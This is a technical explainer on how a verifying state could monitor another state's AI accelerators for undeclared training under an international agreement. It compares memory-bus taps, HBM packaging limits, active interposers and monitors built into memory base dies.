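# Watching an untrusted AI accelerator from a separate trusted monitoring module

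## The problem and the hardware involved

AI accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic of machine learning. The companies that develop the most capable AI systems run tens of thousands of them in large data centres, so most proposals for an international limit on AI development start with finding the chips, counting them, and checking what they are computing. The checking is the hard part, and one proposal is to place a small, separate device beside the accelerators to watch them from outside, so that nobody has to trust the accelerators.

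Suppose State A and State B have agreed not to train larger models for the time being, but both continue to use the models they have. State A runs a data centre with 100,000 accelerators and declares that all of them do inference, meaning they answer queries with a finished model. State B has to confirm this. State A is the prover and State B is the verifier, terms that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) borrows from computer security.

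Sending inspectors through the building would achieve little, because a rack that trained a forbidden model overnight looks the same in the morning as one that served a chatbot. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* points out that computations leave no trace comparable to uranium enrichment, which inspectors at a nuclear plant can measure and which must be much higher for weapons than for power stations.

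Matters get worse if the accelerators come from a company in State A. Modern accelerators keep counters of their own activity and can sign reports about it, but this company answers to State A's government and may have built them to sign false ones. Baker and colleagues stress how unusual this situation is in computer security. The designer, the factory, the operator of the data centre and the user may all be working together against the verifier, which removes most of the parties on whose word one would ordinarily rely. (Distrust can also run the other way: State A may suspect that a foreign chip, or a foreign monitoring device, is there to spy on it.)

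State A will cheat only if it expects to get away with it. Cryptographers call such a party a covert adversary, and *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) applies the term to rival states under an AI agreement. A state that did not mind exposure could leave the agreement. A covert adversary can still be strong, and Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think that a state could assign hundreds of specialists to the job.

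### What State B has to trust

The trusted computing base of a verification scheme is everything that must work as claimed for its verdict to be trustworthy. If State B relied on signed reports from the accelerators, that base would be very large. On NVIDIA's H100, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), such reports depend on keys that the manufacturer fuses into each chip and on firmware whose signature the chip checks at startup. State B would also have to trust the chip's whole design and the factory that made it.

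A single hidden hardware trojan could be enough to compromise that base. A hardware trojan is a malicious change that somebody makes to a chip during design or manufacture. Unlike an ordinary fault, it is deliberate, and its designer may know how the chip will be tested. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) notes that researchers have built trojans that stay dormant during ordinary testing and act only under rare conditions. A chip can therefore pass every routine test and still contain one.

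State B's engineers could, in principle, open an accelerator and inspect its circuit. The chip industry already inspects its own and rivals' chips by stripping them layer by layer, imaging each layer with an electron microscope and reconstructing the circuit from the images. Baker and colleagues considered doing this to AI chips, but the obstacles are considerable. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, with features measured in nanometres. The procedure destroys the chip, so it can cover only a sample. If the designer is the suspect, even a perfect match between chip and blueprint would not rule out a trojan, because the trojan may be in the blueprint. Engineers would then have to understand a circuit of tens of billions of transistors well enough to say that no part of it has a second purpose.

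Baker and colleagues think that parallel scanning and extensive disclosure of designs might eventually make this manageable, at great expense. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, surveyed countermeasures from design to manufacture and found that none suffices alone. So for now, a suspicious state cannot inspect an accelerator to its own satisfaction.

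The alternative is to leave the accelerator out of the trusted computing base and put something much smaller in. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, proposed a standard, open-source processor between each accelerator and the rest of the world, as a substitute for the trusted third party that rival states lack. A monitoring module of this sort is simpler than an accelerator and under less pressure to be fast. It also contains no trade secrets, so its makers can publish the whole design. Petrie and Aarne expect it to be much easier to audit for these reasons, and they suggest several ways to go about it:

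- Auditors could scan randomly chosen modules and compare them with the published design.
- The makers could use FPGAs, chips with a uniform, repetitive structure whose logic the owner loads after manufacture. Irregularities should be easier to spot in them.
- Each site could run three modules from three manufacturers on the same task and go by the majority.

A small module can still be insecure. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state that helps design it may insert a subtle weakness, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that dedicated security chips also have a poor record. Some researchers would therefore reduce the amount of trusted hardware even further. The forum post *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a system in which the two sides need to agree only that simple analogue parts, which both can inspect, are sound. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted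 Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a network gateway designed along these lines. Passive splitters in the optical fibre let one side check the output of a processor that only the other side trusts.

A separate module that works with any accelerator would also avoid the cost of replacing existing chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing just four million H100s with more trustworthy hardware would cost about $120 billion. However, Koopmanschap and Barten regard it as an open question whether outside measurements can cover every case.

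### One server, from the inside out

The compute die is the central piece of silicon in an accelerator. It does the arithmetic, most of which is multiplying large matrices. The die consists largely of copies of one processing unit; NVIDIA's Blackwell chip has 192 of them. It also contains the caches, which are small, very fast memories for the numbers in immediate use. Data moving between the caches and the processing units stays on the die, so an outside device cannot observe it directly.

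Large models do not fit in the caches, so they are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted in the same package as the die. According to Petrie and Aarne, about 3 terabytes per second cross the boundary between die and HBM in an H100, the 2022 NVIDIA accelerator that much of the verification literature uses as its example. No other boundary in the server carries nearly as much data, and this one is inside a sealed package.

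The next boundary out is NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between accelerators, which runs at 900 gigabytes per second. It lets a group of accelerators work on one model almost as if they were a single machine. In the NVL72, a rack that NVIDIA sells as a unit, NVLink joins 72 Blackwell chips through a set of switches. PCIe, the general-purpose bus found in most computers, runs at 128 gigabytes per second and connects the accelerator to the server's CPU and, through the network card, to the wider network. The network card passes data to other racks over a back-end network, while a separate front-end network leads to storage and the internet.

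The data rate falls by a factor of about 23 between HBM and PCIe, which makes the outer boundaries easier places for a tap, a device that copies traffic without controlling it. Baker and colleagues observe that server-level links also follow more open specifications than HBM or NVLink do. However, a tap at the network card would miss most of what happens inside the server. It also couldn't store everything it copied. At 100 gigabytes per second, it would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, and at the speeds close to the chip, in a fraction of a second. A module therefore has to work from samples or process the data as they pass.

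The last piece of hardware is the power supply. Accelerators draw a lot of power and release nearly all of it as heat. A Blackwell B200 can give off 1,200 watts. The supply cable and the cooling system are both accessible from outside the chip. The server's management controller already collects power readings, but it is another processor that State B would have to trust.

### Training and inference

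A model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts them by repeating a cycle of three steps. In the forward pass, the accelerator runs a batch of examples through the weights to produce predictions. The backward pass uses the errors in those predictions to compute a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the error. The optimizer update then changes the weights accordingly. Meta used 16,000 H100s to train the largest Llama 3 model. When so many accelerators share a run, they have to combine their gradients in every cycle, which causes large, regular bursts of traffic between them.

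Inference needs only the forward pass and does not change the weights. The model first processes the prompt, which keeps the arithmetic units busy, and then produces its answer one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. The accelerator reads weights from HBM again for each new token, so memory speed tends to limit how fast the model generates its answer. Very little data leaves the building, because a token takes up only a few bytes, whereas a set of gradients can be as large as the model.

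Sources disagree about whether an outsider can reliably tell training from inference. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the split of computing resources between them as verifiable today or in the near future. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought it would probably be difficult to classify work from measurements such as power draw when a well-resourced state is trying to disguise it. Reinforcement learning makes the distinction harder to draw, because the model generates a great many answers, which is inference, before the graded answers are used to change its weights. A data centre running this kind of training may spend much of its time on work that closely resembles serving users.

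### Two claims to check

State A's declaration can be false in two ways. The log may misdescribe work, for example by listing "inference with model M" when the accelerators were training M further, or it may omit work even if every entry is accurate. In Baker and colleagues' framing, State B must therefore establish both that the declared workload was what State A said it was and that the accelerators did nothing else.

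Checking declared work and finding undeclared work require different evidence. To check declared work, State B can pick log entries at random, rerun them on hardware it trusts and compare the results. This recomputation is one use for the mutually verified data centre that *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes alongside special-purpose monitoring hardware. But recomputation can't reveal work that State A left out of the log. To find that, State B needs to compare the log with the total work the accelerators could have done, given their number, hours of operation and speed. If the declared work makes up only four fifths of that total, State A needs to account for the rest. Baker and colleagues add that the whole scheme is about as strong as the weaker of these two checks, because a prover who wants to cheat will do so where detection is least likely.

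Totals measured from outside are imprecise. Baker and colleagues accept this because they aim to detect only violations that occupy thousands of chips for several months. But in a data centre the size of State A's, a measurement accurate to 2% would leave 2,000 accelerators unaccounted for. That is about as many as the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, which took 56 days on 2,048 H800s, an export version of the H100.

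A monitoring module cannot do everything an agreement requires. Someone still has to decide whether honestly declared work is allowed, and someone has to make sure State A has no undeclared second data centre.

### Three kinds of signal

An accelerator produces three kinds of evidence of its work, which correspond roughly to the on-chip features, network taps and analogue sensors in Baker and colleagues' scheme.

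The accelerator produces some signals itself, including telemetry, such as utilisation, clock speed and operation counts, and attestation, a signed statement about the device and its software. This is the most detailed evidence available, but it is only as trustworthy as the chip that produces it. Baker and colleagues remark that a verifier who could trust the chip's own performance counters would not need external sensors to estimate how much the chip computed.

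The accelerator must send out other signals to be useful. In a large training run it has to exchange gradients with its neighbours, and when it serves users it has to deliver tokens. State A can disguise or pad this traffic, but cannot stop it without giving up the work. Cankaya and colleagues rely on the same fact when they monitor only the cables that leave a data centre, because a secret training run is of little use if its results cannot get out.

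An accelerator also produces physical signals that are hard to suppress, because switching transistors takes current and the current turns into heat. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a GPU's current with a Rogowski coil, a loop that goes around the supply cable without touching the circuit, and used the recordings to detect training hidden among declared inference. Physical signals are coarse, however, since quite different computations can draw the same power.

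Where State B takes a measurement matters more than what it measures. A trojan could alter the wattage that an accelerator's firmware reports, whereas a coil around the power cable responds to the current itself. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a module in a spare PCIe slot could read the contents of HBM, but add that a sophisticated attacker might falsify the data on the way. The accelerator's own circuits would fetch that data, so State B would again be relying on what the accelerator reports about itself. Similarly, a module that copies every instruction on its way into the accelerator has a complete record of what the server requested, but State B can't tell from that record whether the chip did what was requested and nothing more.

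## Why the memory bus of an AI accelerator cannot be tapped from outside

The best place for State B to attach its module would be between the compute die and its memory. A large model does not fit on the die, so its weights have to cross that boundary on every pass. A tap there would not depend on any report from the accelerator. Engineers can rent such taps by the month for ordinary computers, but most AI accelerators have nowhere to attach one.

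### What memory traffic would reveal

Each memory request from a processor consists of an address and a read or write command, and the data travel on separate lines. A tap on the address and command lines would show State B the address and time of every request and whether it was a read or a write, and therefore the volume of traffic. A tap on the data lines would also reveal the values being transferred, including weights and gradients.

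Addresses alone would help a lot in telling training from inference because, as *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out, only training overwrites the weights. For example, a model with 4 billion weights of two bytes each is small enough to train on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. To produce one token for one user, the chip reads all 8 gigabytes of weights and writes well under a megabyte, mostly intermediate results that it will reuse for the next token.

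Training the same model with Adam, a very common optimizer, takes much more memory. The chip also has to store a gradient for each weight, a more precise copy of the weight, and two running averages of past gradients, for a total of 64 gigabytes. At the end of each training step, the optimizer reads about 56 gigabytes and writes about the same amount back. State B could recognise training without knowing any of the weights, just by noticing that the accelerator keeps overwriting the memory it reads on every pass.

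State A could make the pattern fainter by training a small add-on and leaving the model's original weights alone. This is a common and cheap way to adapt a model, and it overwrites far less memory. State A could also scramble the layout. CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues built to protect AI companies from theft, shuffles a model's weights and scatters them across physical memory with almost no loss of speed. A raw capture then no longer shows where one layer ends and the next begins, but the writes still happen.

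If State B tapped the data lines as well, it could check whether the weights in memory are those of the declared model. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which researchers reconstructed neural networks by snooping on memory and PCIe buses. Jain and colleagues explain that this is possible because standard software puts weights in large contiguous blocks and reads them in a predictable order, so an observer can infer the model's structure from the raw bytes. State A would have good reason to object to such a tap, since the weights are probably what it most wants to keep secret.

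### A tap on socketed memory

In most servers the CPU's memory comes on modules, small circuit boards that plug into sockets on the motherboard. A technician can pull out a module, put an adapter in the socket and plug the module into the adapter. This adapter is a bus interposer: it passes the signals on and copies them on the way. (It shares only a name with the package interposer inside an AI chip.)

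In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019) used a bus interposer to defeat Intel SGX, which is meant to protect a program even from the owner of the machine it runs on. SGX encrypts the program's data before they leave the processor. The attack, MEMBUSTER, uses only the memory addresses, which SGX leaves unencrypted because standard memory modules have no circuitry to decrypt them.

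The target was a desktop machine with an Intel i5-8400 processor and one 8-gigabyte DDR4 module. A repeater chip on the interposer duplicated the command signals and sent them to an analyser belonging to the memory manufacturer SK Hynix. Lee and colleagues had to raise the memory's supply voltage slightly to offset the interposer's voltage drop, and they ran the bus at 1,066 MHz, below the module's maximum of 1,200 MHz. Even at this reduced speed, the log of addresses grew by about 4 gigabytes per second and would have filled the analyser's 64 gigabytes in 16 seconds. Comparable commercial analysers rented for $6,500 to $8,000 a month, and one cost $170,000 to buy.

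No single command on the bus contains a full address. Memory chips store data in banks of rows and columns, and the processor opens a row with one command and reads or writes a column with another. Lee and colleagues tracked which row was open in each bank and so recovered the complete location of every request. They then worked out how the processor maps its own addresses onto banks and rows, which Intel does not publish, and matched the result to the memory of the victim program.

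One target was Hunspell, a spell checker. It looks up every word of a document in a dictionary, and each dictionary entry has its own place in memory, so the sequence of addresses reveals the text. The other was Memcached, which keeps frequently used data in memory. In this case, the data was an index of the words in a collection of emails.

The attack missed many memory accesses, because a processor sends a request over the bus only when its caches do not hold the data it needs. With the interposer alone, Lee and colleagues recovered 44% of a document of 10,000 random words and 34% of the words looked up in Memcached on an i5-8400, which has a 9-megabyte last-level cache. *The Wizard of Oz* was much harder to recover, because its words repeat 15.5 times on average and the repeats mostly came from the cache.

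To get more requests onto the bus, Lee and colleagues modified the operating system's SGX driver so that the sensitive data all shared the same small part of the cache and kept displacing one another. Recovery rose to 96% for the random document and 82% for Memcached. Recovering 85% of *The Wizard of Oz* also required running programs on other processor cores to flood the same part of the cache. The spell checker ran up to 36% slower as a result. They had limited access to the analyser and ran each setting only once, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

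State B could not use these tricks, because State A controls the software on its own machines. This matters less for large models, because an accelerator's caches hold tens of megabytes and the weights take up many gigabytes. By the time the chip uses most weights again, other weights have replaced them in the cache.

Because of the caches, however, a tap would not reveal how much arithmetic the chip does. Once a weight is on the die, the chip can use it for one token or for hundreds, and the tap would record a single read either way. An H100 can perform roughly 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from HBM. Memory traffic would therefore be good evidence of the kind of work but poor evidence of the amount, since two workloads with the same traffic can differ a hundredfold in computation.

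### Why HBM offers no place to attach

Chip designers moved the memory into the package to get more bandwidth, and a side effect was that an outside monitor lost its place to attach. A DDR5 module, the current standard for servers, has 64 data lines. An HBM3E stack has 1,024, each running at 9.4 gigabits per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *HBM undergoes major architectural shakeup as TSMC and GUC detail HBM4*. HBM4 has 2,048 lines running at up to 8 gigabits per second each, according to the standards body JEDEC's announcement on Business Wire.

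| | DDR5-6400 module | HBM3E stack | HBM4 stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data lines | 64 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Rate per line | 6.4 Gb/s | 9.4 Gb/s | up to 8 Gb/s |
| Total bandwidth | 0.05 TB/s | 1.2 TB/s | up to 2 TB/s |
| Spacing of contacts | 850 µm | about 40–55 µm | well below 55 µm |
| Distance to the processor | several centimetres | a few millimetres | a few millimetres |
| Connection | socket | soldered inside the package | soldered inside the package |

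Sources differ somewhat on the spacing. Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding* gives about 40 micrometres as the historical figure, while AnandTech's *HBM4 in Development, Organizers Eyeing Even Wider 2048-Bit Interface* forecast that HBM4 would need to go well below 55 micrometres. At either spacing, the contacts are more than ten times closer together than those of a DDR5 module.

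SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* explains that each HBM3E stack needs more than a thousand wires, and that neither a circuit board nor the package substrate, the base on which the chip sits, has room for them. Manufacturers therefore mount the stacks and the compute die side by side on a package interposer, which can hold much finer wiring. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes a memory stack from one of NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra accelerators, with twelve memory dies piled on a logic die. To study the stack, TechInsights had to extract it from the accelerator, cut it into cross-sections and strip it layer by layer.

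A bit read from HBM leaves the memory stack through a microbump, a tiny solder contact, and enters the package interposer. It travels sideways for a few millimetres and goes up through another microbump into the compute die. It never reaches the contacts on the underside of the package, which carry power and outside links such as PCIe and NVLink. *HexaMesh* (2022) puts the spacing of the contacts between a package and its circuit board at 500 to 1,000 micrometres, which is coarse enough for an adapter of the kind Lee and colleagues used, but an adapter there would not pick up any HBM traffic.

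A manufacturer could not easily bring the memory lines out for inspection either. The contacts between a chip and an ordinary package substrate are 150 to 200 micrometres apart. *Cost-Aware Exploration for Chiplet-Based Architecture with Advanced Packaging Technologies* (2022) leaves this type of connection out of its comparison of HBM designs because an HBM interface would not fit.

The only remaining place to tap the bus is the wiring inside the package. *Occamy* (2025) documents a research processor with HBM2E, an earlier generation of high-bandwidth memory with 1,024 data lines per stack. The wires between memory and processor are less than 4.9 millimetres long and 2.5 micrometres wide. They repeat every 4.1 micrometres, so about 17 would fit across a human hair. They take up nearly all the space available to them, and the layers in between contain grounded metal that shields them from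 interference, so there is no room for extra wires. The chips cover the ends of the wires.

If State B's engineers exposed some of these wires anyway, a probe would still disturb the signals. At 9.4 gigabits per second, a bit lasts about 106 picoseconds, in which time a signal travels roughly 16 millimetres, so an 8-millimetre detour through a probe would delay it by half a bit. Memory controllers can compensate for a fixed delay, but a probe also draws off some of the signal and reflects some back, and HBM's driver circuits are only strong enough for a few millimetres of wire. Signal Integrity Journal's *Innovative Interposer Solutions for HBM3/4* lists crosstalk and signal loss among the main difficulties of HBM4 design even without a probe. Lee and colleagues already needed extra voltage on a bus that ran at less than a quarter of HBM3E's rate per line.

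They also had only one stream of commands to follow, whereas an accelerator with eight HBM3E stacks has 128 independent channels, 16 per stack.

Attaching a tap might also destroy the package. Gu and colleagues describe attacks on the inside of a modern GPU package as technically challenging, with a high chance of permanently damaging the silicon. A thief who wants one copy of a model may be willing to ruin several chips, but State B needs accelerators that keep working for months after it attaches the tap. It would also have to open the lid, through which the cooling system removes a kilowatt of heat.

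### Unencrypted but out of reach

A successful probe would find the data unencrypted. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode lets a customer rent a GPU and keep code and data hidden from the machine's owner. In this mode the GPU encrypts what it sends over PCIe, but not what it stores in HBM. Jain and colleagues explain that the hardware instead controls who may read the memory, because encrypting and decrypting every access would slow the chip too much.

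NVIDIA instead relies on the package to protect HBM. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists preventing interposers on buses such as PCIe and DDR memory from leaking data as a goal, but puts "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. Gu and colleagues likewise exclude probing of on-package HBM from their threat model. *LÆGIS* (Yang and Jog) traces the assumption that HBM is safe from snooping through years of academic work on secure GPUs, and reports that NVIDIA treats attacks on HBM as hypothetical.

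State B has the opposite problem to Lee and colleagues, who could attach their interposer in minutes but found the contents encrypted. State A could overcome encryption by handing over a key, but it has no similar way to remove the package. A monitor that the manufacturer built into the package, however, could read everything without a key from the untrusted accelerator.

This may change. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that the Rubin generation protects GPU memory but does not specify whether the chip encrypts its HBM4. If it does, even a monitor inside the package could read only addresses, commands and timing, unless the accelerator gave it the key.

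### Three terabytes per second

Even with access to the memory lines, a monitor would have to handle a very large volume of data. At the H100's rate of 3 terabytes per second, one accelerator moves about 260 petabytes a day. VentureBeat lists higher rates for newer NVIDIA chips, about 8 terabytes per second for the GB300 and 22 for Rubin.

Recording only addresses would help a little, but an H100 would still produce 375 gigabytes of log every second. This assumes that each request moves 32 bytes, which means about 94 billion requests per second, and that each log entry takes four bytes.

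State B could instead record short random samples, which could expose a long violation but might well miss a short one. Recording one millisecond of full traffic at a random moment in every minute would produce 3 gigabytes per sample and 4.3 terabytes a day, which is manageable. But a millisecond is much shorter than a training step, and most of a step resembles inference more closely than the optimizer update does. For the 4-billion-weight model above, the update moves 112 gigabytes and takes at least 37 milliseconds. If a whole step takes one second, about 54 of the day's 1,440 samples would catch an update on an accelerator that trains around the clock. If State A trained only 1% of the time, the expected number would be about 0.5 a day, and on most days State B would catch none. Over a month, the expected number would rise to 16, and State B would almost certainly catch at least one.

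Counting would work better than sampling. The monitor could divide the H100's 80 gigabytes into 40,000 blocks of 2 megabytes and keep a read counter and a write counter for each block. With eight bytes per counter, a report every second would take 640 kilobytes, nearly five million times less than the traffic. The reports would show whether the accelerator had overwritten the weights at any time, and they would reveal very little about the model to State B. But the monitor would have to process all 94 billion requests per second as they passed, which would require dedicated circuitry on every memory channel because a small general-purpose processor could not keep up.

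### Memory outside the package

Some accelerators keep their memory on the circuit board. NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition uses separate memory chips around the GPU, and a board designer could in principle tap the lines between them. NVIDIA does encrypt this traffic in confidential mode, according to its release notes (NVIDIA, 2025). This fits the explanation above, since an outsider can reach these wires.

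SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* describes another case, the Rubin CPX, which NVIDIA announced with 128 gigabytes of GDDR7, a type of graphics memory, instead of HBM. Its memory bandwidth is 2 terabytes per second, about a tenth of the standard Rubin chip's. GDDR7 uses far fewer lines than HBM but runs each at around 30 gigabits per second, so a probe would have fewer wires to reach but less margin for error on each. The memory chips are also soldered down, so a technician could not slip an adapter into a socket.

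Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4* describes a planned variant of HBM with 512 data lines instead of 2,048, wider spacing and longer wires. This variant would not need a silicon interposer, but its wires would still run inside the package.

The host CPU's memory is the easiest to tap. TEE.fail, a later attack on encrypted server memory, used a DDR5 interposer that cost under $1,000 to build. NVIDIA lists 54 terabytes of host memory in a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, alongside 20.7 terabytes of HBM4. Training data and saved copies of a model often pass through host memory, and some training software moves optimizer state there when HBM runs short. But State A can avoid leaving that evidence. At 16 bytes per weight for the weights, gradients and optimizer state together, the rack's HBM has room to train a model with about a trillion weights without moving any of the three into host memory.

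## Placing the monitor inside the chip package

If no probe can reach the wires between an accelerator and its HBM, someone has to build the monitor into the package before the manufacturer seals it. The monitor could go in the interposer, in the bottom layer of each memory stack, or on a separate small chip. State B could also leave the package unmodified and read the memory over PCIe, with the accelerator's help. These options differ mainly in whose work State B would have to trust.

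### An interposer with its own circuitry

A passive package interposer contains only wiring, while an active one also contains transistors and can therefore inspect traffic between dies. In *2.5D Root of Trust*, Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues (2020) used an active interposer to design a trustworthy computer from untrusted chiplets, which are small chips that each do part of a larger system's work. ("2.5D" is the industry's term for mounting chips side by side on an interposer.) They assume that the chiplets contain trojans and run malicious software. Only the interposer and the final assembly have to be trustworthy.

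An interposer can do this job with old technology. Very few factories can make a leading-edge processor, but an active interposer needs only a 65- or 90-nanometre process, and these are about two decades old. In their survey *2.5D Root of Trust*, which shares its main title with the earlier paper, Williams, Nabeel and colleagues (2026) consider it realistic to commission a fully trusted domestic factory to make interposers. The larger features of chips made with these older processes should also make it easier for State B's engineers to compare a finished interposer with its blueprint.

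The 2020 design has 64 small Arm processor cores on four chiplets, and four memory chiplets that all the cores share. A transaction monitor in front of each memory chiplet checks every request against a list of rules. Each rule names a core, a range of addresses, and whether the core may read them, write to them, or both. The monitor blocks any request that no rule allows. In one simulation, the cores split a calculation and a malicious core tried to overwrite a neighbour's result. The monitor dropped the request, returned an error message and alerted a trusted control processor inside the interposer.

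These rules would be useless if one core could pass itself off as another. Nabeel and colleagues prevent this by labelling requests in the interposer. Each core connects to its own interface circuit there, which attaches a fixed identifier to everything the core sends. A trojan can change the contents of a request, but it has no access to the circuit that adds the identifier and no wire to any other core's interface.

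For State B, the identifiers would matter mostly in packages with several compute dies. State B would benefit more from the interposer carrying all traffic between an accelerator and its HBM. The accelerator could not disguise the address of a request, because the memory would then return the wrong data, but it could send extra requests that serve no purpose. An interposer also has its own connections to the package below, so it could send reports without passing them through the accelerator.

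The reported overhead is modest. Compared with the same system without monitors, the 2020 design has a 1.1% longer critical delay (the delay that limits clock speed), uses 13% more power and has 9% more circuit area. The interposer did not grow, because the chiplets on top determine its size. These figures come from a complete physical layout, not a manufactured device.

Williams and colleagues describe a later 64-core design whose added circuitry fills only 2.68% of the interposer. This circuitry includes checkers for the messages that cores exchange to keep their caches consistent, since a trojan could misuse those messages to get around memory permissions. *Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-Based Systems* (2021) reports an average slowdown of about 4% from these checkers. The slowdown was greater for programs that often need data from outside the cache. Large AI models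 need such data constantly, so an accelerator that had to wait for approval of every request would probably slow down by more than 4%.

It is much less clear that the design could keep up with HBM. The 2020 system has a critical delay of 9.83 nanoseconds, so it runs at about 100 MHz. With a 32-bit bus, one monitor handles at most 0.4 gigabytes per second, about 5,000 times less than a single HBM4 stack delivers. The system has almost the same delay without the monitors, so they aren't what makes it slow, but that doesn't mean they would work at HBM speeds.

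A version for HBM would need a lot of parallel circuitry. *Beyond Host-Side Control* (Yogananda and Li, 2026) models an HBM4 stack as 64 independent sections that transfer 32 bytes per access. At full speed, each section handles about a billion accesses per second, so a monitor running at 100 MHz would have to process ten per section in every clock cycle. A nearly empty interposer has room for many copies of such a circuit. State B's task is also easier than that of Nabeel and colleagues, because it only needs to record requests, not block them. The circuit could therefore monitor just the command wires and ignore the data wires. It would still need receivers fast enough for HBM's signals, built in a process that is two decades old.

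The accelerator's maker would have to cooperate closely by supplying bare dies, disclosing the exact position and function of thousands of contacts, and letting a factory and an assembly plant that both states trust do the remaining work.

### Logic beneath the memory

Every HBM stack sits on a base die, which connects the memory layers above it to the interposer and carries all data into and out of the stack. Petrie and Aarne consider HBM a promising place for their monitoring module, which they call a guarantee processor. All leading accelerators need HBM, few companies can make it, and a module there would transfer more easily between accelerators than most alternatives.

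When Petrie and Aarne made this suggestion in 2025, HBM had little or no programmable logic. *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026) explains that manufacturers used to make base dies in a process designed for memory, but HBM4 moves them to a process designed for logic. This leaves room for extra circuits, and some designers already want to move the memory controller, which turns the processor's requests into commands for the memory, from the compute die to the base die.

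Yogananda and Li's simulations of that move give an idea of how much power a monitor would draw. A complete controller, which has to process every request, draws 0.49 watts per stack. Only counting requests should take less. The read and write counters for an H100's 40,000 memory blocks would occupy about 5 megabits. At the 50 milliwatts per megabit that Yogananda and Li assume, they would draw a quarter of a watt for the whole accelerator. A base die may need similar circuits anyway. HBM4 requires the controller to count how often each memory bank opens a row, because too many openings can corrupt neighbouring rows, and Yogananda and Li find that this counting is the best task to move first.

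Petrie and Aarne have more ambitious uses in mind, such as taking snapshots of memory. At 3 terabytes per second, reading all 80 gigabytes of an H100's memory takes 27 milliseconds. The monitor could reduce the weights to a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes, and State B could check whether the hash stays the same from week to week. The monitor would have to take the snapshots at unpredictable times, since State A could otherwise put the old weights back just before each one. The accelerator would also have to stop writing to memory during each snapshot, or the snapshot would mix older and newer data.

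The other use is to repeat a random fraction of the accelerator's calculations. Petrie and Aarne would like a guarantee processor that can check the work of one of a Blackwell chip's 192 processing units. If it checks each operation with a probability of 1 in 192, there is about a 0.5% chance that 1,000 false operations all escape notice. But the monitor can repeat only operations whose inputs and results both reach HBM, and it has to know from State A's declaration what the operation was supposed to be. A correct result also doesn't rule out that the accelerator is doing other, undeclared work.

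Heat limits how much of this a base die could do. *AMMA* (2026), a proposal for an accelerator with computing logic in its base dies, notes that area and power remain tight because the die sits under memory layers that also produce a lot of heat. One processing unit's share of a Blackwell chip's 1,200 watts is about 6 watts. In Yogananda and Li's model of a 16-layer stack, each extra watt in the base die heats the hottest memory layer by 2.3 °C. Adding 6 watts to one stack's base die would raise that layer from 85 °C to about 99 °C, above the 95 °C limit. Spreading the same work over eight stacks would heat the layer by less than 2 °C in each.

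A base die does not normally have its own connection out of the package, so its reports would have to leave through the compute die or through extra package contacts. If the monitor signed its reports with a secret key, the accelerator could suppress them but not alter them. State B would therefore have to treat a missing report as a possible violation.

### Who makes the base die

A monitor in the base die would add the memory maker to the trusted computing base. *PIM-Enclave* (Duy and Lee, 2021) accepts this in a design that puts a trusted processor inside stacked memory to protect a cloud customer's data. It explicitly assumes that the memory device is secure and that nobody can probe its internal connections. State B could assume the device is secure only if it trusted the manufacturer or could inspect the die.

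Yet another company may manufacture the base die. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC makes HBM4 base dies in 12- and 5-nanometre-class processes and will make custom ones in a 3-nanometre-class process. Micron plans to have TSMC make customer-specific base dies for HBM4E, the next version, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron's HBM4E heralds a new era of customized memory for AI GPUs*. TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Weighs TSMC 3nm for HBM4E Logic Dies* (2026) says Samsung uses its own 4-nanometre process. These dies would be far harder to inspect than a 65-nanometre interposer.

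A bigger problem is that NVIDIA plans to use base dies it designs itself. In August 2026 it announced NVHBM, a type of HBM with NVIDIA's own memory controller in the base die. Amazon's chip division will be the first outside company to work with it, and NVIDIA says that its future GPUs will use the same technology. Counterpoint Research points out that NVIDIA now owns the design of this layer and the memory maker builds it to order. If State B distrusts NVIDIA, a monitor in such a die would be part of a chip designed by the company it distrusts. With a standard base die, the accelerator's designer and the monitor's designer could at least be different companies, perhaps in different countries.

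NVHBM would also make monitoring with an active interposer harder. In Yogananda and Li's model of a stack with its own controller, the link to the compute die has half as many data wires, each running four times as fast, at 32 gigabits per second. The link also no longer has to follow an open standard, so State B would depend on NVIDIA to describe accurately what the signals mean.

### A separate guarantee chiplet

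Petrie and Aarne also suggest making the guarantee processor a separate chiplet, which would avoid the question of who designs the base die. The two states could agree on one design, have it made in a factory they both trust, and inspect samples before assembly.

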